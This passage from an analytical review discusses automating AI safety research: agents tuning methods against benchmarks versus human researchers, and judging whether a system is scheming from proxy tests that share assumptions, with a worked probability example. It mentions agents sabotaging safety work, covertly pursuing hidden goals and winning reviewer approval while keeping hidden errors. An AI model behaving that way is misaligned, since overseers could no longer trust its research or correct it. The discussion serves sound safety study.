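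A comparison with people supports the second point. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent's language-model use cost about $4 per hour, and a researcher was paid $150. But the agents had large advantages. They could revise their methods after seeing scores, which the people could not, and their result was the best of roughly 150 methods. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

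In an online version of the study, Chen and colleagues contrast "an objective benchmark" with a fallible human judge. They overstate the difference, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and decided what would count as success. That choice matters, since they also found that methods tuned on one benchmark often failed on others. Still, anyone can rerun a benchmark or add another, and audits that play no part in the search can expose a bad fix. Such work therefore at least partly fails to satisfy the third premise of the argument.

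### Safety judgements without an answer key

Bowkis and colleagues consider a later step, in which developers must decide whether the next AI system is safe enough to use. They call the result an overall safety assessment, which gives a probability that the system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The only direct test would be to put the system where it could do serious harm, so researchers must rely on proxies such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge what those results imply. An overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake, which is the most serious form of the fourth premise.

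The problem can arise without agents sabotaging the work, and human research has it too. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation would make it worse. Training agents to win human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make unfamiliar mistakes or rely on arguments that people can't follow, and they produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. If agents also design the safety metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the research that optimises it.

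Shared assumptions are a further danger when developers combine many results. Suppose there is an even chance that a system is scheming, and that ten studies all find no sign of it. A system that isn't scheming always passes. If the assumption behind the studies is right, a scheming system passes each one half the time, independently. But there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every study. The chance that a scheming system passes all ten is

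$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.101$$

which leaves a 9.2% probability that the system is scheming. Each study on its own misses a scheming system 55% of the time, so someone who treated the ten as independent would use 0.55<sup>10</sup> and arrive at 0.25%. Another thousand studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce the true figure, because it can't fall below 9.1%.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that reviewers will find AI errors harder to catch than human ones. Bowkis and colleagues support this claim with reasons and examples but don't measure it. In the shadow evaluations, experts easily spotted the agents' mistakes, but those experts had spent months on the same questions, and the worry is about questions that have no such experts.

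Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for these tasks, both with unsolved problems. One is to train on related tasks that people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over. Checking whether it has requires a way to judge the harder task. The other is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate the answer. Some of the smaller judgements will still be difficult, and current methods for combining them don't handle evidence with shared errors.

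Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these approaches on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use an oversight method on questions that experts can judge, or agents could work on research that people finished after the agents' training data ends. Using the method to approve a system more capable than its judges would still require assuming that it works as well when the answer is unknown.
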